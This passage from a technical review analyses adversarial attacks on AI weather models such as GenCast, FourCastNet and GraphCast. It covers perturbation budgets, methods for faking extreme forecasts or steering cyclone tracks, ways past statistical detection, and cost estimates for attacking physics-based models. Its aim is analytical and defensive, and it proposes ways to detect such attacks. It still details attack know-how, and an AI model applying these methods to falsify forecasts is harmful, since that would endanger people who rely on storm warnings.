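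Each case is a single example with no count of failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The one-degree grid may also have made the results look better than they would at a finer resolution. One degree is about 100 km near the equator, too coarse to show much of a hurricane's structure. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, attacked tropical cyclone forecasts by a version of GraphCast on a 0.25° grid to generate synthetic storms for research. Standard attacks steered the tracks effectively but did not produce realistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential, and they made the model's usual blurring worse. The same happened with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce blurring. Someone who examines the storm's structure may therefore notice that a hurricane is false even if its track looks right on a map.

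### How large the changes are

The attack by Imgrund and colleagues can change every one of the more than 10 million input values, and the projection limits only their average and spread. According to the paper's abstract, however, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, and the introduction repeats that altering 0.1% is enough. These percentages describe the strength of the added noise, not the number of measurements changed. The paper's description of the attacker also mentions changing only a small fraction of the values at each grid point, but the algorithm contains no such restriction. Mahendran and colleagues repeat this claim when they write that the attack needs access to very few measurements.

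The unit of this noise is the background error. Imgrund and colleagues estimated it by running GenCast one step ahead and comparing the result with ERA5, and then limited the "increase in noise" to 0.25% of its standard deviation. This wording allows two interpretations. The added noise could itself have a standard deviation of 0.25% of the background error, and the case studies, which give the limit as $\varepsilon \le 0.25\%$, suggest so. Or the total noise could rise by 0.25%, which is a much looser limit, because independent errors combine through their squares. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the background error, then

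$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \varepsilon^2} = 1.0025\,\sigma_b \quad\text{gives}\quad \varepsilon = \sigma_b\sqrt{1.0025^2 - 1} \approx 0.071\,\sigma_b.$$

The added noise would then be about 7% of the background error. If the background error were 1 °C, the attacker's changes to temperature would typically be 0.07 °C, compared with 0.0025 °C under a 0.25% limit.

The evidence favours 7%. The axes of the main results are labelled "increase in noise" and run from zero to "+0.25%". The April 2025 preprint by Imgrund and colleagues describes the budgets in the same figure as "represented by the increase in total noise". On this interpretation, the 0.08% needed for wind and temperature corresponds to added noise of 4% of the background error, and the 0.05% needed for precipitation corresponds to about 3%.

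These changes are still small, well within the ordinary error of a short forecast. But the larger figure affects the claim that a single satellite would be enough. Imgrund and colleagues reason that about 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's assimilation, so one accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error, and they chose 0.25% to stay safely below that. They do not specify whether the 1% is a share of the variance or of the standard deviation. Added noise of 7% stays below 1% if they mean variance, because its variance is only 0.5% of the background variance, but it is far too much if they mean standard deviation.

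A satellite's share of the error is also a poor measure of its operator's influence. Data assimilation gives more weight to instruments with smaller expected errors, so a very accurate satellite could add little error but strongly affect the analysis. The poster on the attack by Imgrund and colleagues makes the stronger claim that one satellite "can reliably control any aspect of the weather forecast". But Imgrund and colleagues tested three variables, and they altered the finished analysis without simulating a satellite's measurements.

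### Whether a statistical test would notice

Forecasting centres already discard implausible observations, but their checks are designed to find faults and would miss changes this small. Imgrund and colleagues asked whether a better statistical test could catch the attack. They treat the natural error in the analysis as random noise with variance $\sigma_b^2$ and the perturbation as further noise with variance $\varepsilon^2$, so an attack raises the total variance to $\sigma_b^2 + \varepsilon^2$. A chi-square test for variance divides the sum of the squared errors by $\sigma_b^2$ and checks whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

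They favoured the defender by assuming that the normal variance is constant and exactly known, when in reality it varies and centres can only estimate it. For each target, they took the smallest amount of noise that produced an extreme forecast, exceeding the 0.25% limit where necessary, and calculated the chance of detection.

| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
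| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

These rates give another reason to prefer the 7% interpretation of the budget. If the added noise were at most 0.25% of the background error, it would raise the variance by at most 0.0006%. Chance alone shifts a measured variance by about 0.06%, a hundred times as much, even with 5 million independent values. The test would then flag altered and genuine inputs equally often, and at the same rate for all three variables. The published rates for wind and precipitation instead differ by a factor of 15. A few targets that needed noise far above the limit could also explain this gap, but Imgrund and colleagues report that even the most resistant locations stayed below the limit.

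They conclude from the low detection rates that statistical detection is not a viable defence, and argue for delaying large-scale use of AI-based weather models until the data sources can be fully trusted. ECMWF had put AIFS into operation about two months before the preprint appeared.

That conclusion is too broad because the test uses only the total variance. The perturbation comes from a careful search for a pattern that changes one particular forecast, so it isn't random. Most of the evidence is in where the changes are and how they relate to each other, and the test ignores both.

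As a rough calculation, suppose an attacker adds noise of 4% of the background error to one variable at one level. Over the whole grid of 65,160 points, the variance rises by 0.16%, while chance alone moves it by about 0.55%, so the test would not detect the noise. The projection also allows the attacker to concentrate the perturbation on 1% of the grid, or about 650 points around the target. The total variance stays the same, but each change is ten times as large. Within that area, the variance rises by 16%, against chance fluctuations of about 5.5%. If ten variables showed the same rise, their combined rise would be about nine times the fluctuation expected by chance.

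Real background errors tend to be correlated between neighbouring points, so the defender has fewer independent values than this calculation assumes. Imgrund and colleagues also do not publish a map of their perturbations, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the perturbations cluster, as those of Arif and colleagues did without the penalty for abrupt jumps.

A defender can also use the attacker's method. Because the model's parameters are public, a forecasting centre can compute the pattern of changes that would most efficiently produce a false hurricane at a given port, then check whether the errors in today's analysis line up with it. Under the same idealised assumptions as the chi-square test, a 4% perturbation that matched the pattern exactly would stand out about 90 times above chance across 5 million values. Real attacks would match less well, the centre would have to guess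 the target or check a long list, and natural errors sometimes line up with sensitive patterns too. Even so, the difference is large enough that the chi-square test's 3% detection rate cannot be treated as the best a defender could do.

Imgrund and colleagues partly concede the point in the conference version of their paper, where they mention that the attack does not enforce strict physical relations between variables, so a check for physical inconsistencies might reveal it. But measurement errors also break these relations, and any test for unusual data risks flagging real extreme weather. Discarding good observations while a hurricane develops could do a forecasting centre as much harm as an attack would. Nobody has yet measured how many false alarms a test that uses spatial structure would raise, and a centre would need to know this to decide whether the test is worth running.

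### What the attacker has to know

The attack needs white-box access because the gradient depends on the model's parameters. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that attacks would be much harder if developers stopped publishing their models. Black-box attacks find a perturbation by trial and error, and they usually need at least 1,000 trials. With a model that produces one forecast every 12 hours, 1,000 trials would take 500 days. ECMWF runs AIFS four times a day, which would reduce that to 250 days. Each trial would also require tampering with a live forecast, and the weather would change between trials.

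They suggest two ways around this. An attacker could look for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works in many weather situations, although they do not test whether one exists for GenCast. Or the attacker could train an imitation of the hidden model on the forecasts that a centre publishes, then attack the imitation, hoping that the same perturbation also works on the original. This would also be slow, because the attacker cannot choose the inputs and has to wait for different weather to occur. These obstacles hardly matter for the models ECMWF now uses, since anyone can download AIFS.

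Obtaining the two starting states remains an obstacle, because the attacker needs them before the centre has finished its analysis. The conference version proposes forecasting them from the two preceding states and computing the perturbation from that forecast. It describes no experiment that measures how much of the effect would remain.

Whether the attack works from a forecast starting state needs testing. Imgrund and colleagues define the background error as the error of a 12-hour GenCast forecast, so a forecast starting state would be wrong by at least about one background error. The perturbation that triggers a false extreme is only 3 to 4% of the background error, so the errors in the attacker's starting state would be 25 to 30 times as large as the intended change. The attack could still succeed if the sensitive pattern depends mainly on large features that a 12-hour forecast gets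 right, such as the position of a jet stream. If the pattern depends on details that the forecast gets wrong, much of the effect could disappear, and the attacker would need a larger and more visible perturbation to compensate.

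## Targeted attacks on deterministic forecasting models

AIFS Single and NOAA's AIGFS are deterministic, unlike GenCast, so the same starting state always gives the same forecast. An attacker can run the altered input once and know what the forecasting centre's forecast will be, provided the centre starts from the state the attacker expected.

The gradient is also easier to compute. If the forecast takes $k$ steps, the chain rule gives

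$$\nabla_x A = J_1^T J_2^T \cdots J_k^T\, \nabla A(\hat{x}_k),$$

where the matrix $J_i$ describes how the output of step $i$ responds to a small change in its input. Software runs the forecast forward, stores the intermediate results and works back from the last step to the first. A 24-hour forecast by FourCastNet takes four network runs, compared with 160 for a two-day forecast by GenCast, so the attacker can use the exact gradient. Memory becomes the main constraint, because the stored results pile up with every step.

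### FABLE: false values at chosen places

FABLE (Deng et al., 2025) is designed to make a model forecast exact values chosen by the attacker in a small area. To falsify a temperature forecast, the attacker creates a target by shifting the model's original forecast by 9 to 10 °C at one location at the fifth or sixth forecast step. The shift fades over neighbouring times and, on the global grid, over neighbouring cells. Everywhere else the target equals the original forecast, which keeps the effect local, although the attacker can change the input anywhere on the map.

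To keep the altered input realistic, FABLE works on the differences between neighbouring values. It uses the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces two neighbours $a$ and $b$ with

$$L=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad H=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

$L$ represents the average of $a$ and $b$, and $H$ represents their difference. Adding $h$ to $H$ and converting back raises $a$ by $h/\sqrt{2}$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount. For example, neighbouring temperatures of 10 and 12 °C might become 10.2 and 11.8 °C, which still average 11 °C.

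FABLE applies the transform along latitude, longitude and time, so each block of eight values (two by two by two) becomes one average and seven differences. It then looks for altered coefficients $C'$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\big\|F_\theta(x')-t\big\|_2+\lambda\sum_{j}\omega_j\big\|C'_j-C_j\big\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max|x'-x|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $x'$ is the input rebuilt from $C'$, $t$ is the target and $n$ is the number of forecast values. The sum runs over the types of coefficient. The weight $\omega_j$ is 0.8 for differences along one dimension, 0.5 along two and 0.2 along all three, so the penalty is smallest for fine patterns that alternate from cell to cell. Deng and colleagues attribute the method's low memory use to not changing the block averages, although their pseudocode updates all eight types of coefficient, including the averages.

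The FABLE paper also proves that, under the same limit on the change to each coefficient, the most that altering the differences can disturb autocorrelation (the similarity between nearby values in a series) is no greater than the most that altering the averages can. The proof assumes that the differences are smaller overall than the averages, which is normal for weather data. Because it compares only worst cases, it does not establish that FABLE disturbs the input less than another attack that produces the same false forecast.

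The bound $\varepsilon$ is very loose. It lets each value change by up to 2.5 standard deviations, measured over all places and times. Near-surface temperature in ERA5 has a standard deviation of 21 °C, largely because the poles are so much colder than the tropics, so the bound permits a change of 53 °C at a single point. The average change was far smaller.

Deng and colleagues tested two models. CLCRN, a graph-based network, predicted daily temperature and rainfall 12 days ahead at 1,320 points in North America, using the NLDAS dataset. FourCastNet predicted temperature and solar radiation three days ahead from ERA5 data, on a grid with cells about 600 km wide at the equator.

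The FourCastNet that Deng and colleagues attacked differs a lot from the published model, because they retrained it to read 12 past maps of one variable and produce 12 future maps at once. The perturbation therefore doesn't need to persist through repeated forecast steps, and the attacker can alter 12 input times instead of one or two. Solar radiation is also an odd choice of target, since the ERA5 variable with the abbreviation they use is sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, which anyone can calculate from the date and time.

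The following averages for ERA5 temperature come from the published totals, assuming that the target area covers nine cells at all 12 forecast times and that the published input change is an average per value. ALA is an ordinary gradient attack that other researchers designed for renewable energy forecasts.

| Method | Change to input | Miss inside the target area | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
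| FABLE | 0.18 °C | 0.6 °C | 0.02 °C |
| ALA | 0.44 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.01 °C |
| Best of several random perturbations | 3.6 °C | 7.3 °C | 5.4 °C |

FABLE changes the input less than half as much as ALA but misses the target by about five times as much. Both still come close to the target, whose centre is 9 to 10 °C away from the original forecast. FABLE does less damage than ALA outside the target area on three of Deng and colleagues' four datasets, but not on this one, although they write that it consistently does less.

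Attacks on rainfall forecasts were much less successful, and no method got much closer to the intended rainfall than random noise did. FABLE's total error inside the target area was 69.4 in standardised units, compared with 69.0 for random noise and 63.0 for the best gradient attack.

The temperature attack could probably be stealthier than the main results suggest. On the North American data, a tenfold increase in $\lambda$ cut the average input change by about 80% and increased the forecast's distance from the attacker's target by only 17%. After another hundredfold increase in $\lambda$, the attack did little better than random noise.

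Deng and colleagues also tested standard anomaly detectors on the altered ERA5 inputs. One based on principal component analysis, which flags inputs that don't fit the main patterns in clean data, caught 7% of the inputs altered by FABLE. An isolation forest, which flags inputs that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 95%, and Deng and colleagues conclude that detection needs more sophisticated methods like this one. However, only 65% of the inputs the isolation forest flagged were altered. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, the isolation forest also flagged about half of the clean ones, which would make it useless in a forecasting centre.

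### WAAPO: bringing later weather forward

Arif and colleagues attacked FourCastNet in something much closer to its published form, with 20 variables on a 0.25° grid. Their method, WAAPO, steers the whole forecast map towards a false one. As the target they took a forecast for 120 hours ahead and tried to make it appear after 24 hours, so the false map was at least plausible weather. WAAPO minimises

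$$\big\|F_\theta(x+d)-t\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{k,v}\max\big(0,\|\hat{x}_{k,v}\|_\infty-m_v\big)+\lambda\sum_{k,v}\max\big(0,\mathrm{TV}(\hat{x}_{k,v})-s_v\big).$$

Here $\hat{x}_{k,v}$ is the map of variable $v$ at step $k$, where step 0 is the altered starting state. The first penalty applies when a value exceeds $m_v$, the variable's maximum over a five-day forecast. The second applies when a map's total variation (TV), a measure of roughness that adds up the differences between neighbouring points, exceeds the average $s_v$. After each of 1,000 gradient steps, WAAPO resets the perturbation to zero outside the variables and region the attacker has chosen.

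Neither penalty limits the size of $d$ directly. A temperature of 35 °C in Siberia in January would satisfy the first if somewhere else on Earth were hotter. The published $m_v$ is below 0.00001 for 19 of the 20 variables, which is too small to be the maximum of any such field, so it is unclear how strongly this penalty acted.

When WAAPO could change all 20 variables, the 24-hour temperature forecast came closer to the false target map than to the true weather. It did about as well when it could change only the temperature two metres above the ground. When it could change this temperature only over South America, the forecast changed only within that region and did not match the target there. Arif and colleagues suspect that FourCastNet mixes information between regions, which dilutes a local change. They present these results as maps from what appears to be a single starting date, without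 error figures, so readers cannot tell how closely the forecasts matched the target.

They do report the size of the perturbations, as a ratio to random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on all 20 variables. The ratio is 0.565 for the global temperature attack and 0.105 for the South American one, and on this basis they call the changes imperceptible. But the noise is spread over every variable, while the attack is concentrated in one. If $r$ is the ratio and $p$ the share of input values that the attack changes, a typical change per altered value is

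$$\frac{0.3\,r}{\sqrt{p}}.$$

For the global attack, $p$ is 1/20 and the typical change is 0.76 standard deviations. The South American region contains 200 by 300 of the grid's 721 by 1,440 points, which gives a typical change of 0.59 standard deviations. At 21 °C per standard deviation, these changes are about 16 °C and 12 °C. If Arif and colleagues measured the perturbation in the same standardised units as the noise, as this calculation assumes, a forecaster could spot the attack on a temperature map.

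### Steering a cyclone's track

Attackers may care more about a hurricane's forecast track than about the temperature at a grid point. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) presents Cyc-Attack, which alters GraphCast's input so that a separate program, TempestExtremes, finds a false cyclone track in the forecast. TempestExtremes looks for low-pressure centres with warm cores and joins them into tracks. The paper treats it as a black box because its fixed rules provide no gradient, although an attacker can read those rules in its open-source code.

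Deng and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate TempestExtremes so that they could compute a gradient. Cyclones occupy less than 0.01% of grid points at any time, but the first version of the network marked false cyclones at 0.67% of points, or more than 400 points on a one-degree map. Training it on slightly enlarged cyclone areas cut the false detection rate to 0.02%, but also lowered the share of real cyclone points it found from 99% to 81%.

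Cyc-Attack first edits the finished forecast until the imitation finds the desired track. It then searches for an input from which GraphCast produces a forecast similar to the edited one near the old and new tracks. Finally, it refines this input directly against the imitation. The second stage gives the third a useful starting point, because the attacker can change only two input states but has to control 38 forecast steps, which cover nine and a half days. On one graphics processor, the full attack took about nine minutes per target and used up to 38 GB of memory.

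Deng and colleagues tested the input attack on ten major cyclones, allowing each value to change by up to three standard deviations. A track counted as a hit if at least half of its points lay within 2° (about 220 km) of the target. The hit rate was 65% for Cyc-Attack (11 of 17 tracks) and 4% for ALA (1 of 25). Both methods should have the same number of targets, so the totals are probably the numbers of tracks found in the altered forecasts, and 65% may not be the share of targets that the attacker achieved.

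The attack's success depends heavily on how far the target is from the hurricane's original track. For Hurricane Zeta (2020), the attack reached targets averaging 180 and 240 km from the original track. With a target 480 km away, the forecast followed the false track only at first. At 755 km, the original hurricane disappeared from the forecast and no new one appeared near the target. The attack could also remove Zeta's track when that was its only goal, so in this case at least, hiding a hurricane was easier than moving it far.

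The altered inputs are less realistic than Deng and colleagues suggest. They report that the altered geopotential slightly exceeds its natural range in their data on 285 cyclones. At 300 hPa, its highest value is 104,380 m²/s², compared with a natural maximum of 96,788. This excess is more than a third of the natural range and puts the pressure surface about 770 m higher than anywhere in those data. A simple check for impossible values would catch it. Deng and colleagues suggest a tighter bound as a remedy, but do not report how many tracks the attack could still move under that bound.

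Their own detector, also based on principal component analysis, caught three of the ten altered inputs at a threshold that 5% of clean inputs would exceed. When they reweighted the variables using examples of the attack, it caught eight, with no false alarms on the clean versions of the ten cases. A defender who knows the method can therefore detect many more altered inputs at this threshold, though ten cases are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. At the strictest threshold, which 1% of clean inputs would exceed, neither version caught any.

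### Attacks without the target model's parameters

An attacker without the target model's parameters could compute a perturbation on a public model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. This could be tested by computing a perturbation on GraphCast and applying it to NOAA's AIGFS, a fine-tuned version of GraphCast. If the perturbation still moved a hurricane in the AIGFS forecast, keeping the fine-tuned parameters secret would give little protection. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Arif and colleagues test transfer between forecasting models.

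In the most relevant recent work, *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) use GenCast to look for changes to the atmosphere that might weaken extreme rain, rather than to attack forecasts. They compare their method with the published attack on GenCast, using all 219 events in 2022 that exceeded a threshold for extreme rain and changing only temperature and wind. The attack took 14.1 seconds per event and reduced rain in the target area more than their method did, but it also distorted the forecast more elsewhere. They treat transfer to other models as one of three signs that a change is physically plausible, and conclude that their changes are more plausible than the attack's. A method designed to produce natural-looking changes may therefore also produce changes that transfer better, which would make it useful to an attacker.

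Black-box attacks that rely on repeated trials have done badly. In the cyclone study, Deng and colleagues tried to estimate the gradient by randomly changing the finished forecast and running TempestExtremes on the results. After an hour and a half on the ten cyclones, this had produced none of the desired tracks. The task was easier than a black-box attack on GraphCast's input, because the changes did not have to pass through the weather model.

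*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that attackers can easily raise a forecaster's errors without knowing anything about the model. The paper tested forecasters of general time series, such as road traffic, river flow and births, rather than weather models. It leaves the much harder task of producing a particular false forecast to future work. Its datasets are also far smaller than a global weather state, so the result is weak evidence about black-box attacks on GraphCast or AIFS.

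### Comparing the studies

The table includes the GenCast attack for comparison. "SD" means the standard deviation of the weather variable itself.

| Attack | Model | Input altered | Attacker's knowledge | Budget | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE, Deng and colleagues | One-variable FourCastNet | 12 past maps | White-box | 2.5 SD per value | Up to 3 days | Temperature within about 0.6 °C of the target |
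| FABLE, Deng and colleagues | CLCRN | 12 past daily maps | White-box | 2.5 SD per value | Up to 12 days | Close for temperature; no better than noise for rain |
| WAAPO, Arif and colleagues | FourCastNet, 20 variables | Temperature in one starting state | White-box | No direct limit; about 0.6 to 0.8 SD used | 24 hours | Closer to the target than to the truth globally; no match in the regional test |
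| Cyc-Attack, Deng and colleagues | GraphCast, one-degree version | Pressure, wind, temperature and geopotential in two states | White-box model, black-box tracker | 3 SD per value | Up to 9.5 days | 65% of tracks matched |
| Imgrund and colleagues | GenCast | All variables in two states | White-box | 0.25% more total noise | 2 days | False extremes, on average at a third or less of the budget |

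The budgets cannot be ranked by size because they limit different quantities. FABLE and Cyc-Attack cap the largest change to any single value, while the GenCast attack caps the overall spread of the changes. The units differ even more. An SD of 21 °C includes the contrast between the Arctic and the tropics, whereas Imgrund and colleagues measure their noise against the error of a short forecast, which is perhaps 1 °C. Ueyama and colleagues report that the original GenCast code sets the limit at 0.07 in normalised units, which is consistent with interpreting the 0.25% as added noise of about 7% of the background error.

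The results are just as hard to compare, because the studies report different measures (a summed temperature error, a map, a matched track or a crossed threshold) at lead times from one to twelve days. Readers therefore cannot tell from the table whether GraphCast is easier to attack than FourCastNet or GenCast. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, such as the one between Cyc-Attack and ALA, which used the same model, targets and bound for both.

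None of these studies attacks AIFS or a rainfall nowcast, which covers only the next few hours. Nor do they pass a falsified observation through quality control and data assimilation, or test a perturbation computed from an estimated starting state. Using an estimate could weaken the attack more on deterministic models than on GenCast, whose random noise forces the search to find a perturbation that works under varying conditions. Anyone with the published code could check this by computing the perturbation from a six-hour-old forecast and adding it to the real analysis.

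## Whether the attack exploits the model or the atmosphere

Small changes in the real atmosphere can grow into different weather within days, so a large response to a small perturbation does not by itself show that a forecasting model is faulty. The perturbations that made GenCast forecast false extremes may exploit a real instability in the atmosphere or an error in what GenCast learned. If the error is GenCast's alone, a physics-based model that starts from the same falsified state will not forecast the false hurricane, and forecasters can catch the attack by comparing the two forecasts. If the instability is real, the physics-based forecast will also be wrong, and the comparison may not reveal the attack.

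### Running the same perturbation through two models

To find out, a researcher can run both models from the genuine starting state $x$ and again from the falsified state $x+d$. If $G$ is the physics-based forecast, the quantities to compare are

$$F_\theta(x+d)-F_\theta(x) \quad\text{and}\quad G(x+d)-G(x).$$

Comparing the changes the perturbation causes in each model's forecast, rather than the forecasts themselves, removes most of the ordinary disagreement between the models. Suppose the perturbation adds 20 m/s to GenCast's wind over London. If it adds 18 m/s in the physics-based model, the atmosphere is probably sensitive to this perturbation. If it adds 1 m/s, nearly all of the effect comes from GenCast.

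The physics-based model usually has a finer grid and some variables that the data-driven one lacks, so the researcher has to interpolate the perturbation to the finer grid and leave the extra variables unchanged. GenCast has to use the same random noise in its runs with and without the perturbation. The researcher also needs a random perturbation of the same size as a control, to measure how differently the two models respond to a change that wasn't designed as an attack.

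None of the attack studies described so far reports such a comparison. Meteorologists have made it with perturbations that resemble ordinary analysis errors.

### How the models respond to ordinary errors

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They use "butterfly effect" to mean a specific kind of sensitivity to the starting state, in which tiny errors grow extremely fast in thunderstorms and other areas of rising moist air, then spread to larger and larger weather systems. Smaller errors grow faster, so better observations cannot extend forecasts beyond about two weeks.

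They took several slightly different versions of one ECMWF analysis, which represent the uncertainty in that analysis, and ran both models from them for three days. They then repeated the experiment with the differences shrunk to 0.1% of their original size. To measure how far the forecasts spread apart, they used the difference kinetic energy,

$$\mathrm{DKE}=\mathrm{var}(u)+\mathrm{var}(v),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two horizontal components of the wind and the variance is taken over the set of forecasts.

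The models broadly agreed when the initial differences were at their original size. Pangu-Weather's DKE rose 2.3-fold in three days and ended at about half of ICON's, with a similar geographical pattern. When the differences were shrunk, ICON's DKE rose sharply within hours, while Pangu-Weather's only tripled in three days and ended about 100,000 times lower than ICON's.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, extended the test to Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physical equations and a neural network. In the most detailed ICON run, DKE grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. DKE is a squared quantity, so the wind differences grew about 300-fold, from 0.1% to roughly 30% of ordinary analysis uncertainty. No data-driven model reproduced this in a physically consistent way, and some showed no fast growth.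 GraphCast came closest to ICON's speed, but its growth was numerical noise that was mostly unrelated to where it was raining. The fast growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM disappeared when they ran on CPUs instead of GPUs.

From about the second day, forecasts spread at a similar rate in all the models. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found a similar agreement among 50-member ensembles. On scales of about 4,000 km and above, the data-driven ensembles, including version 1 of AIFS ENS, spread much like ECMWF's physics-based one. But the spread in the data-driven ensembles came mostly from noise inside the models, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of changing the input. All three studies also start from the same date, 26 June 2021, which Selz and Craig chose for its strong thunderstorms over North America.

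Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data. The analyses from which the models learn contain errors a thousand times larger than the shrunken differences, so the archive has no examples of how such small differences grow. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the effect's absence more generally to the lack of small and fast processes in the data. They ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The one-hour version came much closer to ICON's fast error growth, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. They also trained 12 networks with the same design and loss function on data of varying completeness from a simplified system of equations. As the data became more complete, fast error growth again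 appeared and forecasts of the large-scale variables got worse.

Data-driven models are therefore less sensitive than physics-based ones to very small ordinary errors, and about equally sensitive to errors of normal size. General oversensitivity cannot explain why the attacks work. But an attacker looks for the worst perturbation, and average growth reveals almost nothing about that. Suppose a model has a million independent directions in which its input can change. One of them grows 100-fold and the rest do not grow at all. A random perturbation then grows by a factor of

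$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2+999{,}999}{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 1.005,$$

or 0.5%. Someone who tests the model with random noise would conclude that it is very stable, while an attacker with the gradient would find the one direction that matters.

### Perturbations designed to have an effect

Selz and Craig argue that a perfectly trained deterministic model should make similar forecasts from slightly different starting states, because its training data are too inaccurate to tell those states apart. By this argument, a false hurricane caused by a perturbation of 3 to 4% of the background error looks like a fault in the model, but the argument concerns ordinary errors that have been scaled down, and a designed perturbation is small only when each value is measured separately.

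By the earlier estimate for GenCast, a 4% perturbation coordinated across 5 million values is about 90 times the typical natural error in the same pattern, if natural errors are independent. If that natural error typically changed the wind over London by 0.3 m/s after two days, the perturbation would add about 27 m/s, assuming a proportional response. Neither GenCast nor the atmosphere would need to be unusually unstable for this to happen. However, natural errors are correlated, which makes the ratio smaller because it grows with the square root of the number of independent values. With only 10,000 independent values, the ratio would be 4, and GenCast's response would be harder to explain without a fault in the model.

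The closest thing to a direct test comes from research on predictability. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast's gradient to adjust the starting state, as an attacker would, but their goal was to make the forecast match the weather that followed. The adjusted states gave skilful forecasts for at least 33 days, more than twice the usual limit. Pangu-Weather's forecasts also improved when started from the same states, by a smaller but statistically significant amount. They conclude that the adjustments partly corrected real errors in the starting state and partly compensated for GraphCast's own biases.

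An attack found with the same kind of gradient may well be a similar mixture. The experiment cannot determine the proportions, because Pangu-Weather, like GraphCast, was trained on ERA5, and a change that works in both models could exploit an error they share. A physics-based model such as ICON or ECMWF's IFS would be a better second model, although it would have errors of its own. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that disagreement with a physics-based model does not by itself show that a data-driven model is wrong.

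### Whether physics-based models are too expensive to attack

Mahendran and colleagues accept that attacks on physics-based forecasts are possible in principle, but call them "unfeasible" because finding the perturbation would take too much money and time. Elsewhere in the white paper, they describe the tool for finding such a perturbation as a mainstay of numerical weather prediction.

This tool is the adjoint model. For small changes, a physics-based forecast responds almost proportionally, so a matrix $M$, the tangent linear model, can approximate how a change $d$ in the starting state alters the forecast: $G(x+d)-G(x)\approx Md$. The adjoint is the transpose, $M^T$. It works backwards from the forecast to the starting state:

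$$\nabla_x A \approx M^T\,\nabla A\big(G(x)\big).$$

One run of the adjoint therefore shows how the attacker's loss depends on every value in the starting state. The gradient of a neural network has the same form, with the product $J_1^T \cdots J_k^T$ in place of $M^T$. Machine-learning software computes this gradient automatically, while meteorologists must write an adjoint for their physical equations and update it whenever the model changes.

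Forecasting centres use the adjoint in four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var, which looks for the starting state whose short forecast best matches observations made over several hours. If an attacker replaces the mismatch with the observations by the loss $A$, the same procedure searches for

$$\min_d\; d^T B^{-1}d+\lambda\,A\big(G(x+d)\big).$$

The first term is already a kind of budget, because it penalises changes that are large or unusual compared with the expected background error.

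Meteorologists have made such calculations to explore whether people could control the weather. Hoffman (2002), in *Controlling the Global Weather*, proposed steering it with small, calculated changes. Henderson and colleagues (2005), in *A 4D-Var Study on the Potential of Weather Control and Exigent Weather Forecasting*, computed small changes to a physics-based model's starting state that would alter a simulated hurricane. ECMWF has also used the adjoint to find singular vectors, the perturbations that grow fastest over a chosen period, and added them to the starting states of its physics-based ensemble. A forecasting centre has therefore routinely computed damaging perturbations of its own model, though for a different purpose.

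The computing cost is high but not prohibitive. In the 2023 study by Selz and Craig, each ICON experiment with a grid spacing of 20 km took 2,900 core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour). If one round of an attacker's search, a forecast followed by an adjoint run, took five times as many core hours as one of these experiments, fifty rounds would take 725,000 core hours, or about $36,000 at an assumed 5 cents per core hour. Selz and Craig used 1.3 million core hours for their single experiment at 2.5 km.

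Time is a bigger obstacle, because the rounds have to run one after another and finish before the centre makes its forecast. Centres meet their own deadlines by running the adjoint at a coarser resolution and over a short period, and an attacker could do the same with some loss of accuracy. The attacker would also need the centre's physics-based model, or one that behaves like it, and people who can operate an adjoint. The approximation becomes less accurate for larger changes, for longer forecasts, and where clouds and rain respond abruptly. Mahendran and colleagues are right that a physics-based model is harder to attack, but these difficulties do not rule out an attack.

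A public data-driven model removes most of these obstacles. Each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16 core hours, about 1/180 of the core hours used by the less compute-intensive ICON experiment. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) computes gradients through GraphCast forecasts of up to 32 days (128 steps) on a one-degree grid, so long forecasts are no great obstacle either. An attacker can therefore try hundreds of targets and dates in advance and choose the ones that need the smallest changes.

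An attacker might also use the same model against physics-based forecasts. Selz and Craig note that most data-driven models appear to reproduce the fastest-growing large-scale perturbations, citing a 2025 study of the storm Xynthia by Baño-Medina and colleagues. If that is correct, an attacker could compute a perturbation with GraphCast, using little compute and no adjoint, and apply it to the IFS. This would work only to the extent that the perturbation exploits real atmospheric instability. If it does work, returning to physics-based forecasts would not fully remove the threat.

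### Adversarial training

The usual way to make an image classifier resist evasion is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. For a weather model, this would mean minimising

$$\sum_t \max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_t+d),\,x_{t+1}\big),$$

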